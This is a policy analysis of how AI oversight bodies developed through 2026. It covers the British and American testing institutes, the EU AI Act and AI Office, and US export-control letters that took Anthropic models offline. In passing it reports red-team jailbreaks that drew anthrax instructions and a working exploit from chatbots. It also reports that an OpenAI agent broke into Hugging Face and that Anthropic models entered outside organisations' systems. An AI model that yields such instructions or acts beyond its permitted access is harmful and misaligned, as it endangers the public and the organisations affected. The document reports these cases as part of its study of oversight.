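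The British institute kept its political support after it was renamed. By May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also AI adviser to Prime Minister Keir Starmer. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, had been its interim director since September 2025. Other employees had come from the intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies, and the institute worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on new threats.

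These connections seem to help the British institute get access to models. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access. It published findings six days later. The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and companies use its reports to fix the gaps. One of its teams used thousands of automated prompts to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax.

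The security links also make the institute less open than an academic laboratory. According to The New York Times, the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Developers do not tell its researchers how they train their best models, so the institute can show that a safeguard fails but may be unable to identify what in the training caused the failure.

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. The government then postponed the bill repeatedly, and in the summer of 2026 the institute still had no regulatory powers. The delay may be a sign of path dependence, since a voluntary system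 that already gives ministers early access to new models makes a difficult bill seem less urgent. It could equally reflect reluctance to annoy American companies or the American government, and the public evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Money and staff in 2026

Comparisons of the two budgets look inconsistent because they count different things. Congress gave the American centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* shows that this came out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, and out of $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole. The centre's share of NIST's money was about 0.5 per cent. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brought the centre's total for 2026 to about $15 million.

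The Associated Press reported that the centre's $10 million was about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer included the loan in the centre's funding and found that the British institute had almost six times as much, which implies just under $90 million. The £360 million (about $480 million) that The New York Times gives for Britain must therefore cover several years.

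| | American centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Money for 2026 | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff in mid-2026 | About 30, if Britain has more than three times as many | About 100 |
| Most recent known head | Acting director (November 2026) | Interim director (May 2026) |
| Founding statute | None | None |
| Power to compel testing | None | None |

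Neither institute can match what AI companies pay. Staff below senior leadership at the British institute earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many turned down far higher pay elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* says that AI companies often pay researchers with new doctorates twice the American government's usual pay limit, and senior researchers five times as much or more. It proposes a separate research centre that the Commerce Department would fund and an outside organisation would run, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Such a centre could set its own salaries, though the last few centres of this kind took about 18 months to establish.

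### What lasted and what did not

The American centre's daily work has changed less than its official purpose. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had done since the Biden administration. Some of its best-known staff had stayed, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined as head of AI safety in 2024. The voluntary agreements survived and expanded to more companies. Methods are easier to preserve than mandates because they stay with the people who use them, and a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack is as useful to a centre for innovation as to a safety institute.

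But this continuity is fragile. The Associated Press reported in November that staff had left the centre, and a team of about thirty can lose much of its knowledge when a few people go. The companies can also send their models elsewhere, including to the British institute, private evaluators and now the National Security Agency.

The centre lost its original name and aim, and most of its freedom to publish. It may have had little independence to lose, since no law protected its director or its findings, and a Commerce Secretary could always have given it orders. It had seemed independent because it belonged to NIST, and politicians usually left NIST's scientists alone. That custom gave way once frontier models became important enough for the White House to care about the results.

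None of the usual sources of lock-in is strong for the US centre. The government has spent little on it, no firm needs its approval, and no other agency has to use its results. Closing the British institute would mean losing more, including a much larger staff, classified partnerships and a place in companies' release plans, but ministers could still do it without a vote in Parliament.

### Placement or political backing

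NIST's place in the government seems to have held the American institute back. The institute was a tiny part of NIST's budget, and its director had to go through the head of NIST and the Commerce Secretary to reach the president. Federal pay rules also limited its hiring. In Britain, Leung had direct access to the prime minister, and the Treasury was likely to fund a unit created at Downing Street's request.

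But the United States could have overcome most of these disadvantages without moving its institute. The British institute also sits inside an ordinary government department, and ministers gave it the budget and pay scales it needed. Congress could have done the same for NIST. Instead, it set a limit of $10 million under President Biden in 2024 and set the same limit again under President Trump for 2026. The shortage of money therefore came before the hostility to "safety" and the dismissals.

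Being placed inside NIST may have helped the institute survive the change of administration in January 2025. A unit attached to Biden's White House would have been an easier target than a group of scientists in an agency that dates from 1901. The American centre is now moving towards the kind of placement Britain chose, and many people see this as a threat. Working close to a leader brings money and influence when the leader wants rigorous public testing, but it makes interference easier when the leader wants something else.

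Political backing therefore explains more of the difference than placement, though two cases that differ in so many ways can't prove it. A British prime minister with a majority controls both the department and its budget, while an American president has to persuade Congress to pay. Transformer notes that copying the British arrangement might not work, partly for this reason. Its evidence on results is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their 2026 models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre, but the centre may have delivered findings privately or in classified form.

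The planned move to the White House will be a better test of whether placement was the main problem. If it was, the centre should soon have more money and more influence over decisions about new models. If the centre gains access to the president's advisers but its budget stays at $10 million and its reports stay secret, the original choice of NIST mattered less than it seemed.

### Copies in other countries

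Other governments soon copied the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on AI safety science. That November, an international network of institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. The network's founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China and India have since set up similar bodies outside the network.

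These countries copied the task more closely than the choice of host organisation. Japan put its institute in an agency that promotes information technology, Singapore used a university research centre, and South Korea chose a state-funded electronics laboratory. France linked several existing laboratories under the office that coordinates national security. The European Union's member is its AI Office, which, unlike the others, has a law to enforce.

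Some of these institutes might have appeared anyway, since every government had seen the same rapid progress in AI. But direct evidence shows British influence on at least one of them, Australia's. Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and the country opened its own centre the next year. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney, who helped organise the visit, told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template. Most of the copies also share its limits, in that they rely on voluntary access and cannot stop a release.

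The network could generate increasing returns of its own. Members have run joint tests to check whether they get the same results from the same model, and each new member that adopts the shared methods makes them more useful to the rest. Companies also have reason to want the methods to last if one set of tests can satisfy several governments. But the network has no authority over its members and has not kept them from changing their names or aims. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its own name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

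### A statute for the American centre

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the centre into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish it within NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre would evaluate American and foreign models, make voluntary agreements with developers and define which systems count as frontier systems.

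The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law each year. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He said nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer adds a procedural reason: House rules kept the bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts.

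Judging by Lewis's figures, a statute would make closure less likely. But the centre's problem in 2026 was interference, and the bill would have done much less about that.

| What happened in 2026 | What the bill would change |
|---|---|
| Officials removed one director within days, and his successor soon left | The director would need relevant experience, but would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal |
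| The administration stopped most publication | The director could choose to publish evaluations but would not have to |
| Staff began reporting informally to the White House | The director would join White House discussions of AI policy and could send advice directly to the National Security Council |
| The centre changed its name again | Congress would have to approve a new name |

Its strongest and least conspicuous protection may be that the director would have a legal right to take part in White House discussions. That right might have given the centre a voice when officials were deciding what to do about Anthropic's models.

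Other clauses, as obscure as the procedural one that began the European Court's rise, could restrict oversight for longer than their drafters intend. The bill gives the centre no regulatory or enforcement powers. It also forbids any federal, state or local government to regulate a company's related activities using information that the company shares with the centre. The ban would encourage companies to be frank. But if Congress later wanted to license frontier models, the government's most experienced testers would hold evidence that the licensing agency could not use unless Congress first amended the law. Companies that had handed over their models on these terms would have good reason to fight the amendment.

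A sunset clause in the bill would end the law after five years. The centre might not close, since a Commerce Secretary could presumably keep running it by executive decision, as secretaries do now. A fixed date would still oblige Congress to review the arrangement, which it never had to do with the 510(k) route for medical devices.

Whether the centre should stay in NIST remains unsettled. The bill says that the Commerce Secretary "may" study whether to move it to another part of the department or make it a separate agency there, so a secretary who likes the present arrangement could choose not to order the study. Some legislators have discussed moving the centre out of Commerce altogether, to the Department of Energy, State or War. Energy has security expertise and supercomputing agreements with AI companies, while State knows more about diplomacy and War about military uses. Supporters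 of a move also argue that the Commerce Department's main job, promoting economic growth, can conflict with safety testing. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would take the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department.

Moving the centre to the War Department might make companies warier of showing their models there, and more of the results would probably become secret. The FDA kept its powers when it changed departments because they came from a statute, whereas the centre has no powers of its own and depends on its staff and the goodwill of companies. Passing a statute before moving the centre would be safer.

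Obernolte's bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that nothing might happen for a while, and that a frightening incident could then create sudden interest in strengthening the centre. Congress passed American drug laws in much this way, using bills drafted before the disaster. If the same thing happens with AI, legislators in a hurry may well adopt Obernolte's text, including its ban on using the centre's evidence for regulation.

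## The European Union's AI Act and its AI Office

The American testing centre still has no statute, but the European Union (EU) began writing a binding AI law before the current institutes existed. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force on 1 August 2024. Changing its main provisions requires the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments vote, which should make early choices harder to reverse in the EU than in the United States or Britain. Yet legislators added a chapter to the draft before adopting it, and in 2026 they postponed a large part of the Act before that part had applied.

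### A law built for products

The Commission proposed to regulate AI through a system that the EU already used for toys, lifts and machinery. Since 1985, many EU safety laws have set only general requirements and left the technical details to European standards bodies. A product that follows these bodies' harmonised standards is presumed to meet the law. The manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, a check against the requirements that sometimes involves an outside certifier, and may then sell the product throughout the EU.

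To apply this system to AI, the Act sorts most AI by its use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, describes four levels of risk. The law bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications, must go through a conformity assessment. Systems at the next level down, such as chatbots, must tell people that they are dealing with AI. Everything else has almost no special duties.

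The EU has no general power to regulate technology, but Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national laws to keep the single market working. Its product laws rest on that article. The standards bodies, certifiers and market inspectors for those laws already existed, and many AI systems would be parts of machines or medical devices that the laws already covered. Stix predicted that governments would respond to AI with whatever legal texts they had.

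The Commission's impact assessment considered a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, and compulsory requirements for every AI system regardless of risk. The Commission chose compulsory rules for high-risk uses and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. None of the options would have regulated a model separately from its uses. This gap was partly visible at the time, because the year before, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a model that could write, translate and answer questions. But few people expected such models to become consumer products within two years.

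### The chapter that nearly failed

A conformity assessment starts from a product's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has none. Carpenter and Ezell found the same problem with drug-style approval. Legislators tried several ways around this problem. In late 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the talks among governments, suggested exempting general-purpose systems from most of the rules. In December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the governments agreed to apply some high-risk requirements to such systems and let the Commission work out the details later. In June 2023 Parliament proposed separate duties for the underlying models.

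In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They wanted companies to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting, and the Act seemed at risk until Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December, after three days of talks.

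The deal layered a chapter on general-purpose models on top of the product-safety rules. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks (large-scale harms such as cyberattacks or loss of control), report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

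The 2023 decision to adopt binding rules on models is the clearest critical juncture among the AI cases so far. The decision-makers are known, and they narrowly rejected a real alternative. The choice also seems to have mattered, because a new proposal for such rules would probably have been much harder to pass by November 2025, when the Commission was proposing to simplify and delay its own AI law.

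### A threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Legislators needed a way to identify the most advanced models. They chose the amount of computation that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ of them. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

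where parameters are the numbers a model learns and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and falls just below the line. With 120 billion parameters, it needs about 1.08 × 10²⁵ and crosses it.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. A second, much lower figure helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* gives it as 10²³ operations. That figure comes from the Commission's own guidelines, which it can revise alone.

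The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends minor parts of a law without a new legislative process. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and they can extend this period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

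The threshold needs a procedure for updating it. When negotiators settled on 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, perhaps two or three models exceeded it. Epoch AI, a research group, counted more than 30 by June 2025. If the Commission does not raise the threshold, fairly ordinary models will fall under the strictest duties. Better training methods create the opposite problem, since a small model below the threshold may become as capable as the large models of 2023. The Commission can address this by designating individual models, but only if it notices them.

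### Why the Commission supervises the models itself

The 2021 proposal left enforcement mainly to national authorities. In 2023 Parliament suggested an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, though its role would mostly be to coordinate. The final Act gave the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models. The Commission had set up the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, and the office is part of one of the Commission's ordinary departments.

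There were practical reasons for central enforcement. A handful of companies sell the same models in all 27 countries, and few regulators have people who can test them. National authorities enforce the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and the results had been discouraging. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) argues that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that slowed the GDPR. The Commission also had a second template, because it already supervised the largest online platforms directly under the Digital Services Act of 2022.

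A new agency would have taken longer to create. It would also have been constrained by *Meroni*, a 1958 court ruling that limits how much discretion the EU's institutions can hand to separate bodies. Later rulings have loosened the limit, but it still makes legislators cautious about powerful agencies.

Slow progress in the member states suggests that central supervision was sensible. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight countries had told the Commission about their central contact point for AI enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

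Being part of the European Commission makes the AI Office less independent. Commissioners are politicians who negotiate trade with the United States and want a larger European AI industry. The AI Office works on innovation and adoption as well as enforcement, a mild version of the Atomic Energy Commission's double mandate. Most of the companies it supervises are American, and McNeil (2026) points out in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that EU fines on American technology firms have already annoyed President Trump. A commissioner who wanted to avoid a trade dispute could slow an investigation without breaking any law.

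But the Act gives the office's tasks more protection than the American centre's tasks have. No commissioner can redefine them by announcement, as Lutnick did with the centre's, and the EU's courts can review the Commission's decisions.

### The code of practice

The new chapter's duties are short and general, so the Act called for a code of practice to explain how to meet them. Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice* reports that drafting began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models and builds on the safety frameworks that companies had already promised to write.

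Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and the first list, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the duties behind it. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to place more trust in signatories, and that other companies can expect more requests for information. This makes the code sturdier than the American voluntary commitments. The code is also easier to update than the Act, because revising it does not require legislation. The duty to manage systemic risk may therefore last much longer than any particular test or procedure.

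### Enforcement from August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Until then, it depended on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Britain's institute received access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, but the Commission did not. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, quotes a Commission spokesperson promising to obtain access "if needed" once enforcement began.

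Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what an evaluation may involve. The Commission can ask for the model's weights and source code, and for as much access as the company's own employees have. It can require the company to turn off logging of what the testers do. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Neither the American nor the British institute has any of these powers.

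It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff to use its powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the evaluation unit at 36. McNeil reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people. According to Christoph, the research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them, and the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Such requests come before any formal investigation. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal dialogue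 with companies as the "first tool of choice", so fines may be a long way off.

That summer, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organisations. EU officials said both companies had told them before the news became public (Euronext), but Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

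Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Legislators wanted to keep the law out of laboratories. But under the Act's preamble, providers of the most advanced models should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, and the exemption would be hard to invoke for a model already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the Act has the same gap that thalidomide exposed in American drug law, and closing it would require new legislation. If the Commission's view prevails, it will be able to examine what companies do with unreleased models under the current Act.

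By late November the Commission was still collecting facts. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it asked both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. In an open letter also signed by two members of Parliament, three civil society groups urged the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

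A less conspicuous provision now lets a company that builds products on someone else's model complain to the Commission if the model's provider breaks the rules, as the trade news site PPC Land explains. Like Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, this route could make enforcement more regular by bringing in a steady supply of cases. But the complainant must give its name, and the provider it depends on can see the file if the case proceeds. Employees may be the better source, since they can report anonymously through a separate tool.

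### The digital omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the harmonised standards that companies needed were not ready. The standards bodies had missed their April 2025 deadline. That November, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the rules until the standards and other support were available, with a latest start date for each group of systems.

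Negotiators expected a deal in late April 2026, but a dispute over the list of product-safety laws that the Act works alongside delayed it (Mondaq). They reached a deal on 7 May. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. It replaced the Commission's conditional delay with fixed dates (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including testing requirements*).

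| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on the output of AI systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |
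| Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The omnibus also enlarged the AI Office's powers. The office now solely supervises most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. PPC Land reports that it also gained powers to carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The law firm Orrick (2024) had pointed out that the Act gave the Commission weaker investigative powers than the Digital Services Act did. Two years later, the Commission had used its right to propose laws to expand its own authority, which is the self-reinforcement that Pierson describes.

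The delays show that legislators can change a statute before anyone has had to comply with it, but that doing so takes considerable effort. The change took eight months and required the consent of Parliament and the member states' governments. If the talks had failed, the original dates would have applied even if the standards were not ready.

The reform also kept the Act's risk classes, harmonised standards and conformity assessments. Legislators argued mostly about when these would apply and how they would fit with other product laws. No serious proposal to regulate AI by another method emerged from the negotiations.

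A postponed rule cannot build much support, however. Companies have little reason to pay for conformity assessments they do not yet need, and firms that prepared early have learned that waiting was cheaper. If the standards are late again in 2027, a second delay will be easier to justify. So far the Act's original product-safety part has had less practical effect on companies than the chapter legislators added in 2023, which could start on time because it relied on a code that took nine months to draft.

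### Copies and refusals abroad

Lawyers use the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules to other countries, either because governments copy them or because companies apply them everywhere. The AI Act has a mixed record of spreading this way, but widespread copying would make it harder to change, since foreign laws and international companies' practices would have been built around it.

| Country | What happened | Comparison with the AI Act |
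|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A law took effect in January 2026 | Special duties for "high-impact" uses and very large models, but no list of banned practices, and fines of at most about $20,000 |
| Vietnam | Legislators passed a law in December 2025 | Also sorts AI systems by risk |
| Brazil | The Senate passed a bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house | Risk classes, banned uses and substantial fines |
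| Canada | A bill on "high-impact" systems lapsed in January 2025 | Fewer categories, with much of the detail left to later regulations |
| Japan | Parliament passed a law in May 2025 | Mainly promotes AI, with no penalties |

South Korea and Brazil borrowed the EU's idea of sorting AI by risk, but both adapted it heavily. South Korea set its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and California chose the same number for SB 53. Neither South Korea nor California would have to respond if the EU changed its threshold. These laws therefore do little to make the Act harder to change, though they may make its general approach look more normal.

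Companies may spread the EU's rules more effectively than legislatures do. A developer that writes one safety framework for both California and the European code has reason to resist changes that would force it to keep two. This resistance protects the framework format more than the EU's risk classes.

The Commission is also pursuing a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk reports that it renewed the effort after President Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026. A treaty that adopted the Act's definitions would constrain the EU far more than any foreign copy of the Act has, because the EU would then need other governments' consent to amend them.

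## Federal agencies, the states and the contest for authority over AI in the United States

The AI Act gives the European Commission the power to order a company to withdraw a dangerous AI model. No American statute makes any agency the regulator of frontier models, and President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on government previews did not create a compulsory licence. Yet ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led to its two newest models going offline worldwide within hours.

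Congress has not yet decided which federal body should oversee frontier models or how much the states may regulate AI. In the meantime, federal officials have mostly relied on powers created for other purposes and on requests that companies find hard to refuse. The Commerce Department, for example, used export law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. The states have passed their own AI laws, some of which the White House wants to override.

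### How Commerce took two models offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners who used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Their report reached the government.

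The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, anywhere in the world, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

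*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the letter had given no technical details to check it against.

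Accounts of who made the decision also differ. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and that such evaluations were the job of its AI testing centre. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said no review by other departments was necessary. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, the White House chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and several business leaders. In that version, Lutnick apparently mattered less than the others, and the centre's tests hardly mattered. In both accounts, a handful of people could make the decision without consulting anyone outside their circle.

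OpenAI was preparing to release its own new model, GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's were offline.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both | |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic disables both | |
| 25–26 June | Commerce exempts a list of trusted partners from the licence for Mythos | News breaks that the White House has asked for a limited release, and OpenAI starts with a small group of partners |
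| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | |
| 7 July | | OpenAI announces a public launch for 9 July |

Anthropic got its models back by changing its safeguards and making promises. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also said it would work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

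Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices made the request, and that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. No letter compelled OpenAI to comply, but it agreed, though it said this was not how it preferred to release models. The testing centre then ran more tests, and OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official was right about the law, but it would have been reckless for OpenAI to treat the request as optional when its main rival had just lost its two best models overnight.

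### A new use for export law

Commerce can privately inform a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. According to Just Security, the 2018 export control statute allows these letters for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, and Commerce has used them fairly regularly to limit sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Lutnick turned this kind of letter into a way to recall a commercial AI service, which is conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's sense.

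The conversion stretched the old rules. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had also said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. One of the letter's two legal grounds concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered foreigners from every country, including allies.

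Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a user's access counts as a "release" of technology under the regulations, because the user receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code. This part of the regulations also excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. Commerce could reply that a foreign rival can train its own model on millions of Fable's answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has often complained about. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis at least plausible, because "technology" includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some answers about cyberattacks might qualify. That argument could support a ban on dangerous answers, but it is much weaker support for a ban on the whole model, because most of the model's answers have nothing to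 do with weapons.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Congress seems to have thought that the Commerce Department lacked this power. If the bill becomes law, much of the conversion will have a firm basis in statute.

The courts may never settle the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a judge may have nothing left to decide. A developer whose model is offline has more reason to negotiate than to sue, since it loses customers every day and a lawsuit can take years. Officials can therefore repeat the practice without having to defend it in court.

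Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order's voluntary path. AT&T wrote its 1913 letter under a similar threat, and its promises weakened as the threat receded. The new voluntary arrangement will probably depend on whether companies still believe that Commerce would act.

Export law is also limited to foreigners, so the letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans. It worked as a recall only because the company could not tell which users were foreign. After June, every developer has a reason to learn to verify nationality, and one that does could keep a dangerous model on sale throughout the United States.

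Commerce has set up few rules or procedures for using this power. It could give developers a common standard by adding a category of AI models to its published control list, as Mayer Brown suggests. Kessler said he expected more rules on releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Members of both parties were unhappy with his approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Even Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as it uses a fair and transparent "statutory process".

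### A task force led by the intelligence director

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026, a few days after six companies signed the White House Accord. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) observed that he had not said what powers it would have. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Its vice chairmen are Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made head of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025; and Scott Kupor, who took charge of the federal personnel office the same year.

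The task force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Clayton and the national cyber director run a group working on the Accord, and Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government about hacks, bypassed safeguards and similar problems, Stan reports. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

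No Act of Congress lets the task force fine a company or take a model off the market. When it told companies in October that it would not tolerate late incident reports, the threat depended on what other parts of the government could do, such as sending another export letter or withholding contracts. The next president could dissolve the task force without asking Congress.

The task force's work could outlast it. The National Security Agency already uses a classified test to decide which models the June order covers. If companies also get used to reporting incidents to a defence official, and the best testers hold security clearances, a civilian regulator created later would have to depend on the security services or repeat years of their work.

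There are good reasons to involve security officials. Intelligence agencies know what foreign hackers are attempting, and companies may confide more in an office used to keeping secrets. But security officials also decide which harms count. The task force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyberattacks and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models. Unfair hiring software, fraud and harm to children are not on that list. The agenda may still grow, because Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

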